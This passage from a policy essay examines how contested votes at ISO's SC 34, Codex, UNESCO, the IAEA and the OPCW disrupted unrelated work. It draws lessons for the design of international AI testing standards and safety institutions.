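One of those was New Zealand, which had voted against Office Open XML. According to another of Updegrove's readers, it joined after its open source society lobbied for a counterweight to Microsoft's supporters. Like Malta, New Zealand did not reply to the October ballots, so its membership also raised the quorum.

Whether the October ballots would have passed without the newcomers depends on which countries count as new. Holman's two memos name eleven. Updegrove's list adds Côte d'Ivoire, Cyprus, Trinidad and Tobago, and Turkey. Of all these countries, only Poland and, on one ballot, Romania replied.

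| Countries left out as new | Members remaining | Replies from them | October ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eleven in Holman's memos | 27 | 13 (48%) | fail by one reply |
| Those eleven and Updegrove's further four | 23 | 13 (57%) | pass |

Turnout was already poor. The liaison ballot would have failed on either count, and Holman had complained of a "disappointing response" to an earlier ballot when he wrote the memo welcoming the first five newcomers. On the wider count, enough older members replied to each October ballot to make up for three newcomers who didn't reply, but not four. Fourteen of the fifteen newcomers ignored the RELAX NG ballot, and thirteen ignored the one on NVDL.

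Jelliffe's figures have a similar flaw. He counted 11 members that had joined after mid-2006 but before the latest arrivals, and that had never replied to a ballot on a draft. According to Holman or Updegrove, five of the 11 were late arrivals, which leaves six. Even so, ten of the 23 older members, including China, France, India and Norway, ignored both October ballots. If just four or five of them had replied, even to abstain, each ballot would have reached its quorum with all the newcomers still on the list.

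Jelliffe also pointed out that SC 34 had only ten participating members about eighteen months earlier. Much of its growth began around the 2006 vote on OpenDocument, the rival format that ISO approved first. The committee had therefore absorbed one group of members with a narrow interest before the second group arrived. The new members probably caused the two October failures, but only because the older members had left so little margin.

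### Recovery, and what lasted

Holman put the failed liaison question to the members again, and on 10 November it passed with exactly the 19 replies required. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34's *Summary of Voting on JTC 1/SC 34 N 907* (2007) records 13 approvals, 3 disapprovals and 3 abstentions. China, Kenya, South Korea, Norway and Malta, which had ignored both October ballots, replied this time. Of the five, only Malta was a newcomer, and it abstained.

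By 11 December the committee had approved five items, according to the document register of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34 (2007). The stall had lasted about ten weeks. Reminders and publicity may have helped end it, since one of the silent countries asked Updegrove for links so it could catch up on its ballots. ISO's rules also allowed it to remind a persistently inactive member of its duties and then demote it to observer for at least twelve months. But the same 38 countries were on the list in October and November, so the committee recovered before any member had been demoted.

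The two corrections took longer. The secretariat reissued them with a deadline of 14 January 2008, and in April the committee approved its answers to members' comments on both, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34. Martin Bryan, who led the working group responsible, had expected to finish such work at a meeting in Kyoto in December. The contest therefore seems to have delayed these two items by about four months.

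*Report on WG1 activity for December 2007 Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1/SC34/WG1* (Bryan, 2007) is much gloomier than a four-month delay would suggest. Bryan advised his successor to consider moving the group's unfinished standards to OASIS, an industry consortium, unless ISO demoted members that did not vote. He wrote that ISO was becoming a "laughing stock" because outside bodies could get a standard through faster than its own committees could. Some of his grievance predated the influx, since his small group had struggled with ISO's time limits for years. He was also retiring after two decades of such work.

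The committee kept working. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34's *Minutes of December 2007 Meeting* (2007) record 50 people from 15 national bodies in Kyoto, a new chair and secretariat, and progress in the other two working groups. Turnout was also healthy in April 2011, when members voted on a correction to OpenDocument. *Ballot result* (Cave, 2011) reports 21 approvals, no disapprovals and 7 abstentions.

Trust in ISO itself suffered more after the format passed. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval in 2008, and the management boards of ISO and IEC rejected the appeals that August. Officials from six countries, including Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela, then declared that their governments could no longer assume that an ISO standard was suitable for public use. In Norway, 13 of the 23 members of the national committee on document formats resigned. Still, the countries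 that appealed remained members of ISO.

### Codex and the growth drugs

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies founded in the early 1960s, sets international food standards. It usually adopts them by consensus but may vote if consensus fails. Two of its closest votes concerned drugs that make livestock grow faster, which the United States permits and the European Union does not.

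In July 1995 the Commission adopted limits on growth hormone residues in beef by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. In July 2012 it did the same for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, by 69 votes to 67, again with 7 abstentions. The European Union, China and Russia were among the opponents.

Codex standards are voluntary, but world trade law gives them considerable force. Since 1995, a country whose food rules follow Codex has been presumed to comply with that law, while a country with stricter rules may have to justify them scientifically. The losing side in 1995 and 2012 therefore had reason to think the vote had weakened its legal position. It could also retaliate, since any large member can make consensus on other standards hard to reach.

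The opponents do not appear to have used it. At the session that voted on ractopamine, the Commission also adopted limits for melamine in liquid infant formula and for aflatoxins (poisons made by mould) in dried figs. It continued to adopt standards on many other foods in later years. This is good evidence against a general boycott but weaker evidence against a slowdown, because members could have argued for longer than usual before adopting a standard.

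In December 2012, Russia restricted American meat over ractopamine, the same drug that was at issue in the Codex vote, so the dispute had not spread to another subject. Russia announced the restriction in the week that the US Senate passed sanctions on Russian officials, and the sanctions are at least as likely an explanation as the vote.

Voting briefly became slightly more common after 1995. In 1997 the Commission voted on a standard for mineral water and voted to postpone limits for bovine somatotropin, a hormone that raises cows' milk yield. It had still not adopted those limits when it discussed them again in 2015. If the 1995 vote on beef hormones made members warier of forcing a decision, this delay was one of its harmful effects. But the same countries objected to somatotropin and the beef hormones for the same reasons, so the limits might have stalled anyway.

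Members also agreed on how to handle disagreements. Under principles they adopted in 1995, when countries agree on how much health protection is needed but differ on other considerations, a country may decline to accept a standard without necessarily preventing Codex from adopting it. Members must now make every effort to reach consensus, and the rules of procedure allow a vote on a standard only if those efforts fail. In 2003 the Commission added practical advice, such as settling the science before drafting begins and holding informal meetings on contested points.

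These rules did not end the dispute. About a decade after the ractopamine vote, the Commission took up zilpaterol, a related growth drug. Supporters argued that Codex's scientific advisers had found safe residue levels and that refusing to act on their advice would undermine the whole system. Opponents objected to drugs that serve only to fatten healthy animals, and thought a forced vote would damage Codex. Members could not agree on how the 1995 principles applied. The Commission voted in 2022 to advance the residue limits and in 2023 to adopt them. Voting remained an exception over that decade, and members used it largely for growth drugs.

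### What an AI testing standard would share with them

Damage to unrelated work was clearer at SC 34 than at Codex, even though the Codex dispute was more serious and set the United States against the European Union and China over food safety and trade. Most of the countries responsible for the damage at SC 34 had no quarrel with anyone. A national body there could obstruct work by not answering an email, and it lost nothing by doing so, whereas opponents at Codex would have had to obstruct other standards deliberately and would have lost standards they wanted themselves.

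An AI evaluation standard could go through much the same process as Office Open XML, because JTC 1 has an AI subcommittee, SC 42. It could also attract the same kind of member. If governments required a particular test before a model could be sold, developers would have a strong reason to encourage friendly national bodies to join the committee in time for the vote. Few countries have specialists who can judge such tests, so many of the new members would probably ignore the next ballot on how to log a test run. A four-month delay did little harm to RELAX NG, but a similar delay could leave an AI testing standard describing models that developers had already replaced.

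Informal work, such as the joint tests that national AI institutes now run, may avoid this problem if no formal quorum has to approve it. A formal committee could guard against it by treating silence on routine matters as consent. SC 34 had done this in March 2007, when it first put the XML Guild question to members. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34's *Default letter ballot due 2007-06-24* (2007) counted no response as assent. But a weak proposal can then pass because nobody has read it.

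Restricting new members fairly is harder. Updegrove considered a rule that would stop countries from voting for about six months after joining, but he worried that it would shut out countries that had learned of a standard late and had a real interest in it. When a reader proposed capping how fast a committee could grow, he replied that this would entrench the older members just as developing countries were starting to take part. He later suggested giving full membership only to observers with a record of voting. In AI, where many governments already suspect that a few countries will write the rules, requiring a voting record would be easier to defend than a waiting period, because any country could build a record.

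Codex members fought over ractopamine because they were voting on a permitted level and could not agree on whether the drug should be in meat at all. An AI standard could reduce this kind of conflict by describing how to measure how much a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack, and leaving each government to decide how much help is too much. Governments that disagreed about the limit could still use the same test. The choice of test would still affect which models appear dangerous, so a government that expected its own companies to do badly might oppose the test as firmly as it would a limit.

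## Membership votes that cost UNESCO and the atomic energy agency American support

In 2011, a single vote on Palestinian membership cost UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, more than a fifth of its income. Unlike SC 34, which could put a failed question to its members again and pass it weeks later, UNESCO could not fix the problem with another vote. The lost money had supported unrelated work on schooling, ocean science and tsunami warnings.

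### The 2011 vote and two older laws

On 31 October 2011 UNESCO's General Conference admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. A state outside the UN needs two-thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, and Palestine received 88%. UNESCO's voting list (2011) shows that America's allies were divided. Germany, Canada and Australia voted no with the United States and Israel, France voted yes, and Britain and Japan abstained.

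The United States stopped its contributions the same day. It had been paying 22% of UNESCO's budget, about $80 million a year, and it cancelled a $60 million payment planned for November, Associated Press (2011) reported. The Obama administration wanted to keep paying. But two laws from the 1990s prevented it, as the Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Educational, Scientific, and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)* explains. One bars American money for the UN or any of its specialised agencies that gives the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) the same standing as a member state. The other bars contributions to any UN-affiliated organisation that grants full membership as a state to a group without "the internationally recognized attributes of statehood".

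The PLO had applied to join in April 1989, and UNESCO's members repeatedly postponed the question for 22 years. Congress passed both laws during that time, so members could have known long before they voted that admission would end American funding.

A law that cuts funding automatically makes a threat more credible, because no diplomat can offer to drop the punishment. That inflexibility became a disadvantage once the threat had failed. President Obama asked for UNESCO's dues in his budgets for 2013 and 2014, along with authority to waive the laws, but Congress did not grant the authority and UNESCO went without the money. Critics argued that a waiver would encourage Palestine to apply to other UN agencies, and they wanted to keep the threat credible for the next vote.

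### How the cut reached tsunami warnings

UNESCO was $72 million short by the end of 2011. It then cut its budget for 2012 and 2013 by 29%, from $653 million to $465 million. Israel, which had paid another 3% or so of the budget, had also stopped contributing. UNESCO's director-general, Irina Bokova, reduced spending on staff travel by 73% and on consultants by 70%, and abolished more than 40 posts. She also opened an emergency fund, which had received $75.1 million by late 2013, about 40% of the budget cut.

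The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, a body within UNESCO, coordinates ocean research and tsunami warning systems. Its work had no connection with Palestinian statehood, yet its two-year budget fell by 31%, from $10.4 million to $7.2 million. The commission's *Forty-fifth Session of the Executive Council* (2012) lists the cuts line by line.

| Ocean commission's budget, 2012–2013 | Approved | After the cut | Change |
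|---|---|---|---|
| Tsunamis and other natural hazards | $295,700 | $80,000 | −73% |
| Climate research and ocean observation | $1,010,700 | $159,000 | −84% |
| Health of ocean ecosystems | $647,100 | $130,000 | −80% |
| Coastal management and regional work | $445,900 | $125,000 | −72% |
| Governing meetings and coordination | $610,000 | $110,000 | −82% |
| Staff | $6,966,000 | $6,387,568 | −8% |

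The commission kept most of its staff but lost most of the money for their work. It had planned to spend $80,000 on helping countries assess coastal hazards and another $80,000 on climate adaptation in Africa and small island states, but the revised budget funded neither.

In February 2012, less than a year after a tsunami devastated north-eastern Japan, the commission's tsunami experts met in Tokyo. They had recently set up a team to study the areas most likely to produce the largest tsunamis, but lacked the money to start its work, according to the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Working Group on Tsunamis and Other Hazards Related to Sea-Level Warning* (2012). The commission was also unsure whether it could afford that year's meeting of its Executive Council, and considered holding it in only one or two languages. The council did meet in June. The items it sought donations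 for included the old server that sent tsunami emails to 16,000 subscribers and could have failed at any time.

Much of the tsunami work continued because the European Union, Japan, Australia, Oman and the UN Development Programme were paying for nine of the tsunami unit's thirteen staff. UNESCO gave the commission $470,000 from the emergency fund, less than a fifth of what the commission's activities had lost. The council endorsed a list of priorities that donors could pay for directly, including a seismologist to support the stalled team.

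Donations of this kind are usually temporary. Japan was paying for a senior specialist in Paris until May 2012, and the commission had asked for an extension without success.

The United States also remained involved in tsunami work. An American official attended the Tokyo meeting and expected the US government to keep funding the International Tsunami Information Centre, which supports the commission. The laws stopped contributions to UNESCO, but American scientists could still attend its meetings and share what they knew.

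Some of the strain on tsunami programmes came from government savings unrelated to the vote. The same official reported a $4.5 million cut to America's tsunami programme, which threatened its deep-ocean buoys, and Australia was cutting its programme by 7%. But the vote does explain the sudden cut to the commission's budget, which members had already approved at the higher level.

The effect on education is harder to measure. Before the cut, UNESCO planned to spend $57.7 million a year on education, with only about $25 million going to programmes rather than staff. American policymakers worried about losing work they valued, including Holocaust education and schooling for women and girls. Some analysts replied that other countries' donations paid for most of this work. Japan, for instance, paid for literacy classes for Afghan soldiers. UNESCO's supporters pointed out that the offices running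 those classes depended on the regular budget.

Bokova called the overall damage crippling, while others noted that UNESCO had operated without American money between 1984 and 2003. Both could be right, since an organisation can survive on a smaller budget while abandoning many of its projects.

### What the vote caused and what later governments chose

A member loses its vote in UNESCO's General Conference when it owes more than its dues for the current year and the previous year combined. The United States passed that limit in November 2013 and could no longer vote on UNESCO's budget or its next director-general, although it kept its seat and vote on the Executive Board.

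The 2011 decision caused this loss almost by itself, which makes the case unusually clear evidence of spillover. Congress provided between $70 million and $85 million for UNESCO's dues every year from 2004 to 2011, and nothing from 2012. There was no earlier decline to suggest a common cause, and the president was asking for permission to pay.

The later departures are less clearly a result of the 2011 vote to admit Palestine. In 2017 the first Trump administration announced that it would leave UNESCO, citing unpaid dues, a failure to reform and bias against Israel, according to Euronews' *إسرائيل ترحب بالخطوة.. الولايات المتحدة تعلن انسحابها من منظمة اليونسكو* (2025). The dues had gone unpaid because of the vote, but the other complaints were older or had other causes. TRT Español's *Con denuncias de “sesgo antiisraelí”, EE.UU. abandona la Unesco por tercera vez* links the withdrawal to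 UNESCO's decision that year to list the old city of Hebron as endangered Palestinian heritage. The United States had also left in 1984, before either law existed, because it thought UNESCO was politicised and badly managed. A government with the same views might have left in 2017 even if Palestine had never joined.

The United States also chose to return in 2023, but it needed Congress to let the president waive the restrictions. A footnote in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Sec. Blinken Regarding Decision to Rejoin UNESCO* (2023) indicates that a spending law for that year did so. The Biden administration used this authority largely to counter China, which had become UNESCO's biggest contributor. It also agreed to pay more than $600 million in arrears, roughly eight years of dues. The payment came too late to restore the work that the ocean commission had missed in 2012.

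In July 2025 the second Trump administration announced another withdrawal from UNESCO, to take effect on 31 December 2026. The State Department objected both to Palestine's admission and to UNESCO's support for the UN's development goals, which it called a "globalist, ideological agenda", according to TRT World's *US exits UNESCO over Palestine membership, marking third withdrawal in history*. The same administration asked Congress to end funding for most UN bodies in 2026, the Congressional Research Service reports. In September 2026 it also left a European anti-corruption body, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026). Because the administration was pulling back from so many organisations, the vote to admit Palestine 14 years earlier is unlikely to be the main reason for its withdrawal from UNESCO.

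UNESCO has had more time to prepare for this departure than it had in 2011. In November 2025 its members set a budget of $610 million for 2026 and 2027, with lower dues in the second year because the United States and one other member are leaving. They also promised the ocean commission at least 3% of the regular budget and approved a one-off supplement of $31 million.

The commission still expects a large loss. If the two departing members do not pay for 2026, UNESCO will spend $534.6 million instead of $610 million. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Revised Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2026) shows that non-staff funding for early-warning work would then fall from $1.09 million to $0.44 million, while the staff budget would rise slightly. As in 2012, the commission would keep its experts but give them little to spend. It hopes to raise about $3.4 million for early warning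 from donors.

### The atomic energy agency in 1982

In June 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq. The IAEA's members responded that year by ending technical assistance to Israel. They also agreed to consider suspending its membership rights in 1982 if it had not complied with a Security Council resolution on the attack.

If the atomic energy agency had suspended Israel outright in 1981, the United States would have had to leave the agency's General Conference and reassess its participation, according to an American document from that December held by the National Security Archive (1981).

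The dispute was over credentials, the papers that entitle a delegation to take part in a meeting. On 24 September 1982, Iraq's delegate said that the credentials committee had rejected Israel's credentials by seven votes to six, and he asked why its report still listed them as valid. The conference then accepted the report "with the exception of the credentials of the delegation from Israel", according to the IAEA's *Examination of Delegates' Credentials* (1982). This excluded the delegation from that session, but Israel remained a member.

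The United States reduced its presence in the agency and suspended payments while it reconsidered its role. That autumn, according to the UN record, a speaker told the General Assembly that the agency was in the news for this quarrel rather than for its work.

That work included safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, as well as technical projects such as the study of water resources. It is unclear whether either suffered. An agency can usually run for a while on the cash it has, which is a reason to expect little harm from a short suspension but does not show that there was none.

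By the next year's conference the United States was taking part again. According to the IAEA record, when some members wanted to reject Israel's credentials a second time, a delegate warned that the Americans would leave the conference and suspend their participation in the agency if that happened. This made it fairly clear that the United States would take part as long as the agency let Israel do so. Norway, on behalf of the Nordic countries, proposed a motion against the challenge, and Paraguay supported it.

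### Why one break was short and the other long

In 1982 the American government chose to suspend its participation in the atomic energy agency and could choose to resume it. It could therefore bargain by offering to return if the agency did as it asked. In 2011 the government was willing to pay UNESCO from the first day, but it could not do so until Congress provided a waiver more than a decade later. It could not make UNESCO a similar offer, because only undoing Palestine's membership would have satisfied the laws.

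The decisions also differed. Rejecting a delegation's credentials affects one session, and members consider the question again the following year, whereas admission to UNESCO lasts and so does the grievance. This could explain the different outcomes even without the laws, and two cases are too few to separate the explanations fully. But the United States agreed to pay UNESCO again in 2023, while Palestine was still a member, once Congress had allowed a waiver and a president wanted to use it. Lasting membership therefore did not by itself rule out American funding.

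A president with discretion over funding can restore it or withhold it for as long as he likes, so a break can still be long. The 2025 withdrawal happened without a law that triggered it automatically. A law that leaves no discretion does the most harm when the government in office would rather cooperate, as the American government would have at UNESCO from 2011 to 2016.

### Whether the same laws could cut AI cooperation

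The two laws that stopped payments to UNESCO could also stop American payments for AI work. They cover any UN agency or affiliated organisation that admits Palestine as a full member, whatever the agency does. If states created the UN institution for AI that 22 leaders called for in September 2026, and it admitted Palestine, the laws would bar American contributions unless Congress allowed a waiver. The institution might then lose money for testing or incident reports over a question unrelated to AI.

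Soon after the UNESCO vote, an article in The Conversation warned that further Palestinian admissions could shut the United States out of UN talks on telecommunications and patents. Militarist Monitor's *U.S. Halts UNESCO Funding after Palestinian Vote* reported concern about a "cascade" of similar votes in other agencies. Work on AI standards at the UN's telecommunications agency could be at risk in the same way.

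A vote on a binding limit for frontier models would not trigger either law, because both depend on an organisation's membership, not its decisions about AI. The laws also do not cover the network of national institutes that runs joint tests, since it is not part of the UN. Congress could, however, write a new law barring money for any body that restricts American AI models. The UNESCO case suggests that such a law should at least let the president waive it for technical work, or expire unless Congress renews it. Its supporters would probably object that either provision weakens the threat.

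A new AI institution could avoid the existing laws through its membership rules. In November 2012 the UN General Assembly made Palestine a non-member observer state by 138 votes to 9, with 41 abstentions. The United States voted against, but observer status did not trigger the laws, which concern full membership or equal standing with members. An AI institution could offer the same status, or admit only UN member states as full members. Many governments would see either rule as a concession to Washington, so the argument over it might itself become divisive.

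Spreading the cost among more countries would also help. Four countries paid more than half of UNESCO's regular budget in 2011, so losing one of them was bound to hurt. A body that collects AI incident reports might need far less money. The whole tsunami unit had planned to spend less than $300,000 on activities over two years, a sum several governments could easily have shared. Money from other countries could keep an incident office open, but it could not replace reports about American models. The UNESCO laws bar only contributions of money, so they would still allow American officials to send those reports.

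## The chemical weapons inspectorate after its 2018 vote on naming attackers

An outvoted government can also stay in an organisation and contest what it does next, as Russia did at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In June 2018, other members outvoted Russia and gave the OPCW the power to name whoever had used chemical weapons in Syria. That November, members voted on the annual budget for the first time, and they have not agreed on a review conference's concluding document since. OPCW inspectors still continued to visit chemical plants.

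### An inspectorate used to consensus

The OPCW, based in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans these weapons. Its 193 members must declare and destroy any stockpiles they hold, report each year on certain chemicals that could be used in weapons, and let inspectors check those reports. The inspectors belong to a permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, which answers to the Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a seat, and to an elected Executive Council of 41 members.

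Both bodies seek consensus first but can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote. The Conference leaves abstentions out of the count. In the Council, two-thirds of all 41 members must vote yes, so a decision needs 28 votes and an abstention has the same effect as a no.

For years members seldom used this power. OPCW's *Executive Council* describes the Council as generally guided by consensus in practice, and OPCW (2015) reported that the Council adopted by consensus that November a decision expressing grave concern about chemical attacks in Syria. Consensus failed a year later when Russia objected to a text condemning both the Syrian government and the Islamic State group, according to The New Arab's *Watchdog slams Syrian regime, IS for toxic arms use*. The text passed by 28 votes to 4, with 9 abstentions, the smallest possible majority.

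### The power to name attackers

The OPCW's fact-finders could establish that someone had used chemical weapons, but had no mandate to say who. A joint investigation with the UN had that mandate from 2015 and usually blamed Syrian government forces. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in November 2017. In March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain held Russia responsible. Britain and several allies then asked for a special session of the Conference, the first any member had requested since 2002, according to Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018).

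On 27 June the Conference adopted Britain's proposal by 82 votes to 24. McLeish's *Chemical weapons* gives 26 abstentions, while *Sanctioning Syria*, by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders for The Trench, gives 27. The decision let the OPCW identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. It also told the director-general to propose a way of helping other members investigate attacks on their own territory if they asked.

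Supporters argued that the ban would weaken if attackers could expect to remain anonymous. The American ambassador hoped the new power would deter governments and armed groups from using chemical weapons. Opponents mostly objected on legal grounds. Russia held that only the Security Council could take coercive measures against states, and that assigning blame was part of that power. Iran argued that the convention gave the OPCW's staff no right to assign blame, and others thought members would first have to amend it. Britain had taken the matter to the OPCW because Russia could have used its Security Council veto to shield Syria indefinitely.

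Opposition extended beyond Russia's allies. India and South Africa voted against the decision, and Malaysia called it a "rushed job" even though it did not vote no.

### Votes on budgets, Syria and seats

That October the Council considered the 2019 budget, which included money for the new work. McLeish reports that states that had opposed the June decision also opposed this funding, and that the budget fell one vote short. It went to the Conference in November. Members had never voted on a budget before, according to a Reuters report in The Moscow Times (2018). The Conference rejected three amendments from Russia and Iran and then passed the budget by a wide margin.

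| Date and body | Question | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016, Council | Condemning Syria and Islamic State | 28 | 4 | 9 | passed |
| April 2018, Council | Russian plan for a joint Skripal inquiry | 6 | 15 | 17 | failed |
| June 2018, Conference | Naming attackers | 82 | 24 | 26 | passed |
| October 2018, Council | Budget for 2019 | 27 | 5 | 8 | failed |
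| November 2018, Conference | Budget for 2019 | 99 | 27 | 18 | passed |
| April 2021, Conference | Suspending Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | passed |
| October 2023, Council | Budget for 2024–2025 | 34 | 4 | 3 | passed |
| Late 2023, Conference | Budget for 2024–2025 | 98 | 8 | 21 | passed |
| Late 2023, Conference | Limiting chemical exports to Syria | 69 | 10 | 45 | passed |

In *OPCW Member States Must Counter Russian Obstruction* (2021), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish think tank in Washington, counts 29 published votes between October 2018 and March 2021. No equivalent count exists for earlier years, because the OPCW began publishing results only in October 2018. Some of the increase in votes could therefore reflect better records, although the first budget vote was certainly new.

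Voting later became less frequent. McLeish describes eight votes in the autumn of 2018, whereas FDD's *For Russia, a Year of Setbacks at the OPCW* (2024) lists three recorded votes in 2023. FDD infers that firmness works, since Russia obstructed less after members suspended Syria. However, FDD wants members to suspend Russia too, so the inference suits its case. FDD also mentions that Russia may have been trying to protect its seat on the Council. Or Russia may have seen little point in forcing more votes after so many defeats.

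In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office, the first suspension in the OPCW's history. The Council had given Syria 90 days in July 2020 to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities used for a series of attacks in 2017, and Syria did not comply. Fewer states voted no than in 2018. Eight former opponents, including India and South Africa, abstained, and Botswana and the Philippines switched to yes. Zanders warned that governments in the global South might stop taking sides if the votes began to look like a contest between West and East. A 2023 vote on chemical exports drew 45 abstentions, a record for the OPCW, which is consistent with his warning.

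Members also began to contest posts. In March 2023 Romania was the only candidate to chair the Council. An official close to the OPCW told FDD that Russia would support Romania only if other members let Russia keep its Council seat. This was bargaining rather than retaliation, and it failed. In May Russia lost a ballot for vice-chair of the review conference, and later that year it lost its Council seat for the first time. Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania won the three seats open to eastern Europe.

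### Two review conferences without agreement

Every five years the members hold a conference to review how the treaty is working and set priorities. In November 2018 they could not agree on a final document, largely because of the June decision and Syria. A separate dispute about Palestine, which had joined the convention that year, added to the disagreement. The United States wanted a footnote recording that some members did not recognise Palestine as a state, and the annual Conference suspended its session for nine days before members agreed on wording.

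The next review conference, in May 2023, failed because Russia and Syria objected to any mention of Syria's use of chemical weapons, according to *CWC Review Conference Fails to Achieve Consensus* (Rozei, 2023). Members had agreed or nearly agreed on several other subjects, including industry inspections and counterterrorism (Jakob, *Chemical weapon control and disarmament*).

The failure to adopt a document is the clearest harm to work separate from naming attackers. The OPCW needed guidance on which plants to inspect because the chemical industry was growing and inspectors already had a backlog. Albalawi and Burck (2023), of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, point out that the rules allowed members to adopt a document by majority vote. Nobody forced a vote, and some delegations were glad of that. Members could still take up the subjects one by one at the annual Conference, so the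 failure caused delay and lost effort more than permanent loss.

### What the inspectors and chemists kept doing

For years the OPCW planned 241 industry inspections annually. In 2020 it completed only 82 because of the pandemic, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. In 2024 it completed all 200 that members had asked for (OPCW 2025). Most of these were at plants making chemicals not on the treaty's control lists.

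The lower target means 17% fewer inspections than before. Albalawi and Burck link the delays to pandemic restrictions and mention staffing difficulties, which makes the pandemic a more likely cause than the 2018 decision. But members set the target through the budget, so their spending disputes might have had some influence. Inspectors can also have poor access in a particular country even when the total number of inspections is high.

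Destruction of declared stockpiles continued until July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of them. Inspectors had by then verified the elimination of about 70,500 tonnes of the most dangerous agents. This is weaker evidence that cooperation was resilient than it looks, because Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. By late 2018 the only declared stockpile left belonged to the United States, which had voted for the June decision and had no reason to delay destruction in protest.

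China and Japan provide a better test. Japanese forces left large numbers of chemical weapons in China, and Japan is responsible for destroying them with China's help. The two governments voted on opposite sides in June 2018 but kept cooperating. The OPCW carried out 12 inspections connected with this work in 2018 and 13 in China in 2024. Destruction in China was faster in 2024 than ever before, and by the end of that year the two countries had destroyed about 77% of the items China had declared.

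Members also agreed on a matter closely related to the dispute. In November 2019 they added Novichok nerve agents, the family used in Salisbury, to the treaty's strictest control list. Russia made its own proposal and then joined the consensus. FDD suspects that it did so to look compliant, but the decision tightened controls whatever Russia's motive.

If anything, technical assistance grew. Jakob reports 82 training and similar activities between the annual Conferences of 2022 and 2023, and the OPCW counted 97 in 2024, for 2,765 experts from every region. In 2023 the OPCW opened a new laboratory and training centre, which 56 member governments had voluntarily helped pay for. This suggests that the disputes had not deterred donors.

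The exchange of sensitive information may have fared worse. In 2018 the OPCW's director-general asked member states for information about new types of nerve agent. Five years later, according to Jakob, the organisation's scientific advisers still considered the available information on the newly listed agents insufficient. Distrust after the 2018 vote could explain this, but so could ordinary secrecy about how to make a nerve agent. This exchange of information is the part of the OPCW's work most similar to sharing information about AI incidents, because governments decide for themselves how much to reveal.

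### Whether consensus would have ended anyway

Notte, who interviewed Russian, American and OPCW officials, found that agreement on Syria had been breaking down since 2014 and that members increasingly saw the disputes as part of the wider confrontation between Russia and the West. Albalawi and Burck date Russia's policy of obstruction to its military intervention in Syria in 2015 and think the obstruction intensified after the accusations over Skripal. In April 2018, two months before the vote, Dutch intelligence officers stopped Russian agents who were preparing to hack the OPCW's networks.

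So the June decision seems to have caused the breakdown, but it was also partly a result of it. Syria's attacks and the Skripal poisoning helped cause both the decision and much of the later conflict. Russia would probably have rejected a review document that blamed Syria even if the OPCW had never gained the power to assign blame. The invasion of Ukraine in 2022 came too late to explain the votes of 2018 to 2021, though it probably contributed to Russia's loss of its Council seat.

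The June decision probably did cause the votes on the budget, at least at first. Members had quarrelled over Syria for years, and had even voted on it in 2016, without ever voting on the budget. They first did so five months after the June decision, which had added a disputed item to the budget. Opposing that item was part of the original quarrel, but the same budget paid for inspections of chemical plants, so blocking it would have harmed separate work. Some members later voted no for other reasons. Zanders notes that certain delegations did so to complain about how little the OPCW spent on international cooperation.

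Events in Syria since Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 also suggest that the underlying dispute mattered more than resentment over the 2018 vote. The new government let OPCW experts in, and in October 2025 the Council agreed on a faster way to destroy any chemical weapons they found. DW reported that the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal with 67 sponsors. Newsday described the decision as a reward for Syria's cooperation and its willingness to destroy munitions the old government had hidden.

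Restoring a member's rights is much easier to agree on than taking them away, so the July decision does not show that members will agree on the next accusation. The disputed power to name attackers also remains in use. Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists an October 2026 progress report on carrying out the 2018 decision.

### Why routine inspection survived

The convention requires governments to accept inspections of industry. A government that wanted to stop them in protest would have to openly violate the convention by refusing entry to inspectors, or leave it. Albalawi and Burck think leaving would badly damage Russia's reputation and commercial interests. Alexander Shulgin, then Russia's envoy to the OPCW, complained that the West had destroyed the "culture of consensus" but saw no need to change the treaty, according to TASS's *Russia sees no point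 in changing Chemical Weapons Convention, envoy says*.

The OPCW also has a permanent staff, who can prepare the next inspection while delegates argue, and it does not need periodic renewal. Albalawi and Burck contrast this with the small unit that supports the treaty on biological weapons, which continues only if a review conference agrees. If the OPCW had depended on its review conferences in the same way, their failures in 2018 and 2023 could have shut it down.

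Members owe the OPCW fixed dues and can lose their vote if they fall two years behind. Russia was still voting in 2023, so it was presumably not that far in arrears. But UNESCO also charged fixed dues, and the United States still withheld its share. Fixed dues protect routine work only while the largest contributors are willing and legally able to pay.

Being able to vote probably mattered most in 2018, because it limited the damage from the divisive decision. Under a strict consensus rule, like the one in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, any one of the 27 opponents could have blocked the budget. The Council, which has a stricter voting rule than the full membership, did block it for a month, until the full membership could vote. But without majority voting, Britain could not have won the inspectorate the power to name attackers in the first place.

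Most current cooperation on AI safety has none of this protection, so a government unhappy with a decision on frontier models could withdraw from joint tests and incident warnings without breaking any law. A treaty that made some reporting compulsory and funded a small permanent office would be harder to abandon, but the states most likely to object to a limit on their models might refuse to join.

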